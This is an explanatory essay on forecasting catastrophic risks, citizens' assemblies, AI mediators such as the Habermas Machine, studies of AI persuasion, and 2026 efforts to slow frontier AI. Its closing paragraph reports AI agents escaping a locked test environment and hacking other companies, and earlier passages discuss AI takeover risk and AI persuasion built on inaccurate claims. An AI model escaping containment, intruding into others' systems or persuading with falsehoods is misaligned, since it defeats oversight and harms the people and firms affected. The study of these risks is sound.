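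Tetlock and Dan Gardner give the results in *Superforecasting* (2015). About an hour of training in probability made people roughly 10 per cent more accurate for the whole year. Teams were 23 per cent more accurate than individuals. The project also put the best 2 per cent of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in teams together, after which they became about 50 per cent more accurate.

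The project's last improvement was to give more weight to people with good records, then push the weighted average towards 0 or 100 per cent, whichever was nearer. To see why the push helps, suppose two people start from even odds, look at different evidence, and each arrive at 70 per cent, or odds of 7 to 3. Somebody who had seen both sets of evidence would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, which is about 84 per cent. A plain average stays at 70 per cent because it does not account for each person knowing something the other does not.

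The project's combined forecasts beat IARPA's control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second, and IARPA dropped the other four teams. The evidence for training and teamwork is strong because participants were assigned at random. Why the superforecasters improved is less clear, since they got better teammates, more recognition and more practice all at once. Teams can also do harm. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) reports conflicting experiments on whether people should talk before they answer, because discussion can reveal better arguments or make everybody copy the same mistake.

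Most of IARPA's questions closed within about a year. A forecaster who is good at elections may know nothing special about the year 2100.

### The extinction tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), co-founded by Tetlock, tried similar methods on much harder questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, along with dozens of shorter-range events. They first worked alone, then debated in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

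Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked in time to pay the winners, so for the long-range questions FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's answers. It also gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

"Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, a somewhat lower threshold than Bostrom's 15 per cent. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The experts on AI and nuclear weapons each answered for their own subject.

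| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

FRI kept engineered diseases out of the discussions, for fear that participants would invent something dangerous, and asked about them only in surveys. The superforecasters put the probability of a catastrophe from natural and engineered pathogens combined at 1.8 per cent, and of extinction at 0.012 per cent. Bridget Williams, who wrote up these results with FRI, reports that the biology experts put the probability of extinction at 1.01 per cent, but only seven of them answered the final survey.

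Four months of argument in the tournament hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the further off an embarrassing score was, the more people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

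Participants had more ordinary complaints. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote that the discussion was spread over 59 questions when it should have focused on a few decisive ones, and that he noticed nobody with much machine learning expertise. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes him at length. Others, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, recalled waiting a week or more for replies from teammates they knew only by username.

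The experts were also an unusual group. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction very seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The gap between the columns therefore partly reflects the groups' different social circles.

Disagreement about how soon powerful AI will arrive explains only some of the remaining gap between superforecasters and experts. In a later survey, FRI asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent. The experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent, which was still six times the superforecasters' estimate.

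### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, FRI could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. These forecasts would receive Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent.

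These results do not show that the experts were right about extinction too. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on clean technology, where both groups overestimated progress. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and people's accuracy was almost unrelated to how likely they thought any of the catastrophes were.

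### What the numbers can tell us about unprecedented events

Waiting until 2100 would not settle the disagreement about the risk of extinction from AI, which superforecasters put at 0.38 per cent and experts at 3 per cent. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to score the forecasts. If it survives, the superforecasters will earn a Brier score of 0.00001 and the experts 0.0009. But survival is only about 1.03 times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one, so it would barely favour the superforecasters' estimate.

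The forecasts are most credible where past events are a good guide. Participants mostly agreed about global warming and how often the World Health Organization would declare emergencies. For nuclear war, they had to choose which past events to count. In FRI's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, one team reports that different choices changed the estimate by a factor of ten or more. Some people started from zero nuclear catastrophes in 77 years, others started from the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and others tried to count near misses.

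The wording of a question may affect forecasts as much as evidence does. When FRI asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. Wording probably sways experts and superforecasters less, but FRI did not test them.

The tournament sorted dangers by technology, so its results allow only a rough comparison of misuse, instability, accident and scarcity. Nuclear war is mainly a danger of instability. An engineered plague could come from misuse or a laboratory accident, and an AI catastrophe could come from either of those or from a race to develop it. The tournament had no separate question on scarcity, but scarcity affected the nuclear estimates, because participants who expected a nuclear winter to ruin harvests gave higher estimates than those who did not.

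Both groups thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction. Estimates differ on how the other risks rank. Superforecasters rated nuclear weapons about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that engineered pandemics were 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause existential catastrophe, a broader category than extinction. People who rated one danger highly also tended to rate the others highly, which suggests that temperament, as well as knowledge of each subject, influenced the answers.

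The superforecasters put the probability of catastrophe from natural events such as asteroids and eruptions at only 0.05 per cent. This supports the view that technology is more dangerous than nature, but it provides little evidence on whether abundance is more dangerous than scarcity.

The participants agreed more about what to do. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports that both groups would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for preventing extinction. Someone can think nuclear war is more likely than AI to kill 800 million people and still think the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Growth-and-risk models also need a starting level of risk, and trying both 0.38 and 3 per cent at least shows whether the difference changes the policy.

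### Newer panels and machine forecasters

FRI now surveys the same people repeatedly instead of holding one big tournament. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, which puts monthly questions to AI experts, superforecasters and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered questions including whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how the panel returned to a question from its opening round for the first time in June 2026. Regular updates matter because AI forecasts can be out of date within months.

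Open Nuclear Network (2024) published the full report of a separate panel on nuclear weapons. The panel's experts put the chance of a war that kills at least 10 million people by 2045 at 5 per cent, well above the superforecasters' figure. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) studied how a nuclear crisis might escalate and found extraordinary uncertainty. It argues that the forecasts were still useful because they showed where people disagreed, such as over the most likely path from one nuclear explosion to many.

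AI systems may soon do much of this forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compared them with professional forecasters in four successive quarters from mid-2024. The professionals did better in every quarter, though in one the gap was small enough to be due to chance, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. *AI forecasting in 2026* also casts doubt on papers that claim AI has already caught up, because many of them tested models on past events whose outcomes may have leaked to the models.

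The gap between AI and human forecasters looked much smaller by the middle of 2026. Humans took the first two places in Metaculus's spring tournament, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that the best AI systems were about five points behind the top professionals in July and were gaining 0.9 points a month, a rate that would close the gap around the end of the year. But luck plays a large part in a tournament of about fifty questions, and Preseen's system was fortieth partway through the summer tournament.

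Companies that sell forecasts naturally disagree about whether human forecasters or AI systems are ahead. Good Judgment Inc., which grew out of Tetlock's project, said in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that superforecasters still led every part of a benchmark run by FRI in the spring. Lightning Rod, an AI forecasting company, wrote in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* that the gap on the same benchmark was beginning to close by July.

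These systems may change the cost of forecasting more than its accuracy. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked one whether the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. It read 212 sources in five minutes, gave a probability of 7 per cent and charged him $8. Hiring human superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so few officials would do it for a routine decision.

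### Forecasts that nobody uses

American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz later interviewed national security officials to find out why such methods had never become a regular part of intelligence reports. In *Obstacles to harnessing analytic innovations in foreign policy analysis*, they attribute this mainly to bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of what the methods could do. In 2003 the Pentagon had cancelled an earlier planned market, on events in the Middle East, the day after two senators denounced it as betting on terrorism.

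In 2020 the British government started an internal forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar. Within about a year, some 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had used it. The government has published little about which decisions the platform changed.

Governments also ignore warnings that arrive through normal channels. In 2016 British officials simulated an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and concluded that the country was not ready for a severe one. By June 2020, they had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations, partly because staff had moved to planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. In late 2021 American and British officials told their allies that Russia was likely to invade Ukraine. The French and German governments doubted it, partly because they remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. The head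 of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

More accurate forecasts would not have solved the problem in either case. British ministers had a good estimate of the chance of a pandemic, but other work seemed more urgent, and nobody would have thanked them for preventing a disaster that voters never saw. The allies lacked a reason to trust the forecasters, which a public record of scores might have given them.

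Decisions often don't need a precise forecast. If a precaution costs £1 billion and would prevent a loss of £100 billion, it is worth buying whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 per cent. An official who hears 4 per cent from superforecasters and 8 per cent from experts should buy it whichever group is right. In February 2020, superforecasters gave only a 3 per cent chance that the world would have more than 200,000 confirmed cases of Covid-19 a month later. They were wrong, but even 3 per cent was high enough to justify ordering masks.

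Forecasts are more useful to a government when they compare policies. The nuclear panel estimated what would happen if nuclear states reviewed their own systems for ways a launch could happen by accident. According to Pax Sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, experts thought such reviews would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 per cent, from their estimate of 5 per cent to 4 per cent, while superforecasters expected a 10 per cent cut. Williams suggests doing the same for biology, with questions such as how many DNA companies screen their orders.

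These conditional forecasts are hard to score because nobody sees what would have happened if the government had chosen differently. They are also easy to dismiss. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI, with checks on data centres, and they gave probabilities of 1 and 2.2 per cent. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what the systems do well. He may be right, especially since the outcome depends on how hard people like him try. But he notes, with some embarrassment, that he had just been complaining that other people would ignore AI forecasters. A minister could use the same excuse to dismiss any unwelcome forecast.

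### Competence for whom

Some people treat better institutional decision-making as a cause in its own right. *Improving decision making in key institutions*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes forecasting in this cause, alongside voting reform, better corporate governance and offices that represent future generations. 80,000 Hours guesses that 100 to 1,000 people work full-time on the parts it finds most exciting. The cause appeals to people because a better-run government might be better at handling pandemics, AI and nuclear crises, as well as dangers nobody has thought of yet. But 80,000 Hours admits that experts disagree about what to work on, that institutions resist change, and that little is known about whether better forecasts lead to better decisions.

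The Effective Institutions Project, a group that works on the same cause, tried to identify the institutions that matter most. Its top ten for reducing existential risk included the White House, OpenAI, DeepMind, Amazon and the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party. It estimated that $100 million a year of well-designed work could remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk over a century. The group asked readers not to take the number literally, and this caution is justified because the model had more than 1,700 variables and the whole project took about 300 hours.

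Better decision-making can do harm overall, because an institution with bad aims does more damage as it becomes more competent. Suppose the good that each institution does equals the value of its aims multiplied by its skill in pursuing them. If nine institutions have aims worth +1 and a tenth has aims worth −10, an extra unit of skill for all of them changes the total by 9 − 10 = −1, a net loss. If the tenth institution's aims are worth −5, the same improvement adds 4. Whether better decision-making helps therefore depends on which institutions improve, and one powerful institution with bad aims can outweigh many decent ones.

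Defenders reply that the objection applies mainly to neutral tools, such as training in probability, which help anyone who uses them. The Effective Institutions Project distinguishes these tools from work on an institution's aims, which tries to make the institution care about everyone its decisions affect, and warns against improving the skills of institutions that would use them to hurt others. Consultants can follow that advice by choosing clients carefully, but it is harder to follow with methods described in books anyone can read, or with an AI forecaster that costs $8 a question.

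Forecasting tools can serve any aim, but they may do some good even when people with bad aims use them. Russia's leaders seem to have expected a quick victory in Ukraine, and an accurate forecast might have persuaded them not to invade, or to invade with more troops. In a nuclear crisis, better forecasting reduces the danger if each side fears an attack that the other does not intend, since both would then learn that they can safely wait.

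Work on aims avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide which aims are good. If a small group of reformers decides, it is open to the complaint that Cremer and Kemp made about scholars of existential risk. One possible answer is to ask a representative group of citizens.

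## Citizens' assemblies and AI mediators

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, picked partly by lottery, who study a public question for days or months and then recommend what to do. Supporters think such groups can look further ahead than politicians, because members don't have to win the next election, and can speak for the public better than a few reformers. There have been more than 1,000 of them worldwide, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*

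### How the lottery works

Organisers usually invite thousands of people at random. A computer then picks members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. Most assemblies have between 50 and 200 members. International IDEA, an organisation that promotes democracy, describes three phases: learning, deliberation and decision. Members question experts and campaigners, argue in small groups with a trained facilitator, and vote on recommendations.

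The lottery does not produce a fully random sample, because people can decline. Suppose half the population worries about climate change, and organisers invite 10,000 people. If 6 per cent of the worried accept but only 3 per cent of the rest, the pool contains 300 worried people and 150 others. Quotas for age and sex will not correct this. Organisers can add a quota for opinions, as Britain's climate assembly did in 2020, but only for opinions they think to ask about.

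*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reviews research on citizens' assemblies and reports that members learn a good deal, move towards more moderate positions and become less hostile to opponents. This is evidence that members deliberate well, but weaker evidence that they reach the right answer about a distant danger, since nobody can yet check a recommendation or a forecast about 2100.

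### Ireland and France

The two best-known assemblies had very different results.

| | Ireland, on abortion | France, on climate |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 99, and a judge in the chair | 150 |
| Meetings | Five weekends, November 2016 to April 2017 | Seven weekends, October 2019 to June 2020 |
| Task | Whether to change one article of the constitution | How to cut emissions fairly, by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 |
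| Result | 64 per cent for allowing abortion without restriction as to reason | 149 proposals |
| What followed | A referendum in 2018 removed the ban, and parliament legalised abortion up to 12 weeks | A 2021 law contained weaker versions of many proposals |

Ireland's constitution had given a foetus the same right to life as its mother since 1983, and for decades most politicians avoided the subject. The assembly's recommendations were more liberal than many of them expected. A parliamentary committee from all the main parties largely agreed with the assembly's report, and 66 per cent of voters then approved the change. The assembly probably changed few voters' minds, since about three-quarters said in an exit poll that their opinion had not changed in five years. It seems instead to have shown politicians that they could safely hold the vote.

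President Emmanuel Macron set up the French convention after the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax. He promised to submit its proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly as regulations. He immediately rejected three of them, including a lower speed limit on motorways, and ministers and parliament weakened many others. The members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours, which stopped flights on only three routes. In early 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

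The Irish question was easier to turn into law because it needed one yes-or-no vote, which the constitution required anyway, and most voters already wanted change. Many of the French proposals would have cost a particular industry money, so airlines, carmakers and builders could each lobby against the proposals that hurt them. The French parliament had not asked for the convention, and its members felt no duty to adopt its proposals.

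France is better compared with the same Irish assembly's work on climate. In late 2017 its members spent two weekends on the subject and made 13 recommendations, each with at least 80 per cent support. Most members said they would pay higher taxes on activities that emit a lot of carbon, and Ireland has since legislated yearly increases in its carbon tax. The members also recommended taxing emissions from farming, which no Irish government has done. Both assemblies were willing to make sacrifices for the sake of the future, but organised industries still strongly influenced what became law.

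### A global assembly

In 2026 organisers tried the method globally. An algorithm picked points on a map, weighted by population, with slightly more in regions that climate change threatens, according to *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026). Local organisations near each point recruited five to ten candidates, and another algorithm chose one of them, according to *The Civic Assembly* by Global Citizens' Assembly. The 105 members, from about 60 countries and territories, met online for 42 hours between January and March to discuss food and climate change.

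They agreed on 22 "calls to action", each with at least 85 per cent support. One would reserve at least three-quarters of farm subsidies for sustainable methods. Support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the meetings. These figures come from Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026), by Rich Wilson, who works for the foundation behind the assembly. He writes that nobody engineered the shift, which may be true, but there was no comparison group that heard different experts, so one can't tell how much the choice of evidence contributed.

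Wilson also calls this the first assembly of its kind to go global, but 100 people from around the world met online for 68 hours in 2021 to discuss the climate, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis Evaluation Report*. They sent a declaration to that year's UN climate conference.

### Five players and the people who come after them

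Hardly any assembly has directly tested whether voting protects future people, but Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) did so with a laboratory game in *Cooperating with the future*. They put people in groups of five, called generations. Each generation shared a pool of 100 units, and each player could take between 0 and 20. The pool refilled for the next generation if the five took no more than 50 in total; otherwise, all later generations got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 per cent chance of another. Later players could not reward or punish earlier ones, so a purely selfish player would take 20.

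When each player decided alone, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Yet of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation, only four had been left intact. Two were available to the third generation and none to the fourth. In most groups, a minority of greedy players used up the pool. If four people take 10 units each and one takes 20, they remove 60 units and the pool is gone. If each player has an independent 68 per cent chance of showing restraint, the chance that all five do so is 0.68⁵, or about 15 per cent.

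In another version, each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived to the end. Three restrained players could now overrule two greedy ones. With 68 per cent of players showing restraint, the chance of a restrained majority is about 81 per cent. The vote also raised the share who showed restraint to 88 per cent, perhaps because nobody had to fear being the only one to hold back. At that level, the chance of a restrained majority is almost 99 per cent.

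The vote had to bind everyone to preserve the pools. When Hauser and colleagues let two of the five players take whatever they liked while the other three followed a vote among themselves, the pools ran out again. In simulations based on the players' choices, 84 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound all five players, compared with 1.5 per cent when it bound only three.

Majority voting worked in this game because most players already cared about the next group. A selfish majority would have voted to take 20 each, and the rule would have forced everyone else to do the same. The players also knew exactly how much they could safely take, and nobody was paying for advertisements to persuade them that the pool would refill regardless. In the treaty experiments on climate change, cooperation collapsed when players didn't know the safe limit.

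### A law for future generations

Wales has an independent commissioner to represent the interests of future generations. The Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 requires dozens of public bodies, including the Welsh government, to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and to work towards seven broad goals. The commissioner advises these bodies, reviews their work and can publish recommendations, but cannot veto their decisions.

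Supporters' favourite example is a motorway project that the commissioner had opposed. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the project, a new £1.4 billion stretch of the M4 near Newport, citing both cost and environmental harm. The inspector who had led the public inquiry, working under the same Act, had recommended building the road, so the law evidently allowed either decision. Welsh ministers later dropped most of the other big road projects they reviewed, though money was short then too.

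The Act is hard to enforce in court. In 2019 a High Court judge rejected an attempt to use it to challenge a school closure, because it set general aims and did not create duties that individuals could enforce. In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales found examples of better planning but concluded that the Act was not driving the system-wide change its supporters had intended. Its effect on any one decision is uncertain because we cannot observe what would have happened without it. In Hauser's game, the equivalent would be a rule that players must think about the next generation before taking their share, with no limit on how much they take.

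### A machine that drafts agreements

Assemblies are slow and expensive, and few people can take part. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to make some of the work cheaper with the "Habermas Machine", an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which they described in the journal Science in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

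1. The members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses the predictions to hold a simulated election. The leading drafts go to the group.
4. The members rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
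5. The machine uses the criticisms to draft revised statements. The members rank those, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The simulated election contributed most to the quality of the statements, because a voting method that uses full rankings can find a compromise that single-choice voting would miss. Suppose two people in a group of five want to lower the voting age everywhere, two want to keep it as it is, and one wants to lower it for local elections only. If each person had one vote, the local option would come last. But if it is everyone else's second choice, it beats each rival by three votes to two when the options are compared in pairs.

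The experiments had more than 5,000 British participants, according to The Living Library's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that about 56 per cent preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. This is a modest lead, since 50 per cent would mean no difference, but the machine took seconds and the humans took several minutes. Groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements gave minority opinions weight roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, and the revised statements gave them more.

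Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* indicates that only the 200 people in a final test were a representative sample, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 participants that way. The final test produced results similar to the earlier ones. Its participants met online for an hour a week for three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions in groups of four or five. They heard no experts, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), so it left out the learning phase of a real assembly.

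*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also describes an objection from Volpe, a critic who argues that a machine built to maximise agreement may miss the point of deliberation. People can often agree on a statement because it is vague. For example, nearly everyone would support the statement "Governments should take the risks of new technology seriously", but their agreement would not settle anything.

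### Trials since 2024

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the Habermas Machine, or a field trial in which it helped a public body make a decision. Governments have mostly used AI for the simpler job of sorting what people write to them. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes how Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land, and how California used it in a consultation on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Weinberg is enthusiastic about the technology but thinks most public bodies lack the staff to check its output, and notes that there is no agreed standard for such tools.

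The worry is that AI mediators will overstate agreement. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that AI summaries systematically under-represent minority views. They conclude that AI can help in carefully designed settings, but do not claim that it already helps reliably elsewhere. Their caution is more credible because they advocate the approach.

Human attention is the next obstacle. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and come back, however fast the mediator is, and describes a system in which AI representatives would deliberate on their behalf. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups of AI models replaying discussions by 100 human groups reached full agreement much more often than the people had. The task was a reasoning problem rather than a political dispute, but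 an assembly of AI representatives might similarly agree on something that the people it represents still disagree about.

### The mediator as persuader

An AI that helps people deliberate could also steer them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how well AI can persuade. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human arguing for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, were paid for time to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

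| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters, against an AI limited to human speed and length | 0.0 |

The last row suggests that AI's advantage came from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on another subject, AI raised donations by 21 pence and canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

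When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found much less influence in everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points.

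The two studies agree that a focused conversation is powerful. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because chatbot users don't have to sit through an argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) also finds no evidence that AI is having such effects outside experiments.

This is less reassuring for assemblies, because their members agree to spend hours thinking about one policy, reading what the organisers give them and answering questions about it, which most chatbot users won't do. An AI that worked with them would have nearly ideal conditions for changing their minds, and they would vote soon afterwards, before the effect could fade.

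Telling an assembly's AI to be neutral might not do much to stop it from swaying members. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy theories, an AI told only to provide relevant facts and counterarguments reduced people's belief by about 12 points on average. The effect was not detectably different when the AI was told to persuade. Most of the effect came from the facts, so whoever chooses which facts an assembly's AI provides has much of a persuader's power. The Habermas Machine is safer in this respect because it works from the members' own opinions, though its wording could still favour one side.

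Warning people that a chatbot is meant to persuade them has had mixed results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that such a warning reduced the chatbot's influence on all 60 issues tested, while a simple label did little. In *Just the Facts*, a similar warning made no detectable difference. Limiting an AI to human speed and length would be a stronger precaution, although even with those limits it was as persuasive as a coached champion debater. Organisers could also publish the AI's instructions and let people on each side of the question test it before the assembly meets.

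### Who chooses the experts

Human organisers have the same power, because they frame the question, write the briefing papers and decide who speaks. Laurence Tubiana, one of the two chairs of the French convention, had helped to negotiate the Paris Agreement and runs a foundation that campaigns for climate action. She was well qualified, but an opponent of climate policy would not have considered her neutral.

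In the persuasion experiments, 48 per cent of people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader. If a speaker addressed a 100-person assembly in which 60 members opposed a policy, even the lowest of these rates would convert 14 of them and create a majority of 54 in favour. Some people would have changed their answers anyway, and an assembly normally hears both sides, so the real effect should be smaller.

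A good way to check an assembly's result would be to hold two or three assemblies on the same question at the same time, with different organisers and experts. If they reached similar conclusions, the choice of speakers probably didn't decide the result, but if they disagreed, a government would know not to rely on any one of them. This would multiply the cost, but even three assemblies would be cheap compared with most of the policies they discuss.

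### Advice that nobody has to take

Almost all assemblies only advise, and Hauser's game suggests that a vote may achieve very little if it doesn't bind the most powerful players. Some governments have bound themselves more closely to the results. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens has chosen subjects for assemblies since 2019, and the regional parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects.

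Making an assembly's decisions binding would create another problem, because voters cannot remove people who were picked by lot. A referendum solves this, as it did for abortion in Ireland, but the wider public has not spent weekends studying the question as the members have. In March 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes on family and care that originated in another assembly's report. Support within the assembly did not carry over to voters, but the government had altered the assembly's proposed wording, so the defeat doesn't show that voters disagreed with the assembly.

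Assemblies are also slow. Ireland's spent five months on abortion, and France's spent nearly nine on climate. They can't help in a crisis like the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when an officer had minutes to decide, but they could help settle in advance how long a leader must wait before acting on such a warning, or which kinds of research a country should not fund.

A country's citizens cannot bind its rivals, however well they deliberate. The global assembly's plans had the backing of a coalition that included Brazil, but states at the UN had no obligation to adopt them. The Antalya talks failed eight months later despite being the longest climate conference in the UN's history, according to Inter Press Service's *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31* (2026). Hauser and colleagues compare the Kyoto Protocol to their partial vote, in which restraint by three players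 could not make up for what the other two took. An assembly can make a demanding treaty easier for a government to sign by showing that its people would accept the burdens, but it cannot give other governments a reason to sign or a way to check their compliance.

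## The attempt to slow frontier AI in 2026

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said they wanted to slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable models in existence at a given time, but that any company that slowed down alone would lose ground to the others. A country whose citizens want to move carefully has the same worry about rivals who don't. The company heads' argument involves nearly every danger in the earlier cases, and they may have little time to settle it because companies now use AI to build the next generation of AI.

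### Two lists of dangers

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines 50 million people suddenly appearing in one country, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to act ten times as fast as anyone else. He thinks a national security adviser should worry about what these people want, whether terrorists could use them, whether a dictator or a company could seize power with their help, whether they would put everyone else out of work, and what else such rapid change might disrupt.

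William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, drew up a longer list in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and they call the problems this would bring "grand challenges". Both lists can be sorted by source of danger:

| Source | Amodei's risks | MacAskill and Moorhouse's grand challenges |
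|---|---|---|
| Accident | AI with hostile or strange aims | AI takeover; dangers nobody has thought of |
| Misuse | Mass killing with AI's help | New weapons of mass destruction |
| Instability | – | Competitive pressure; a scramble for resources in space |
| Abundance | Seizure of power; mass unemployment and concentrated wealth | Concentrated power; sharing the new wealth |
| Hard to place | Indirect effects of rapid change | Permanent lock-in of one group's values; the treatment of digital minds; damage to public reasoning |

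Some of these entries could go in a different row. A dictator who uses AI to seize power is misusing it, but he can do so only because AI gives its owner so much power. New weapons can also make rivals more likely to strike first. No row covers scarcity, though the scramble for resources in space comes close.

Amodei does not list instability separately because he treats the race between companies as making the other dangers worse. A company that expects to be overtaken may test its model less and miss a fault that causes an accident.

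### The break-in of July 2026

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks without supervision, had escaped from a locked testing environment. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they had hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

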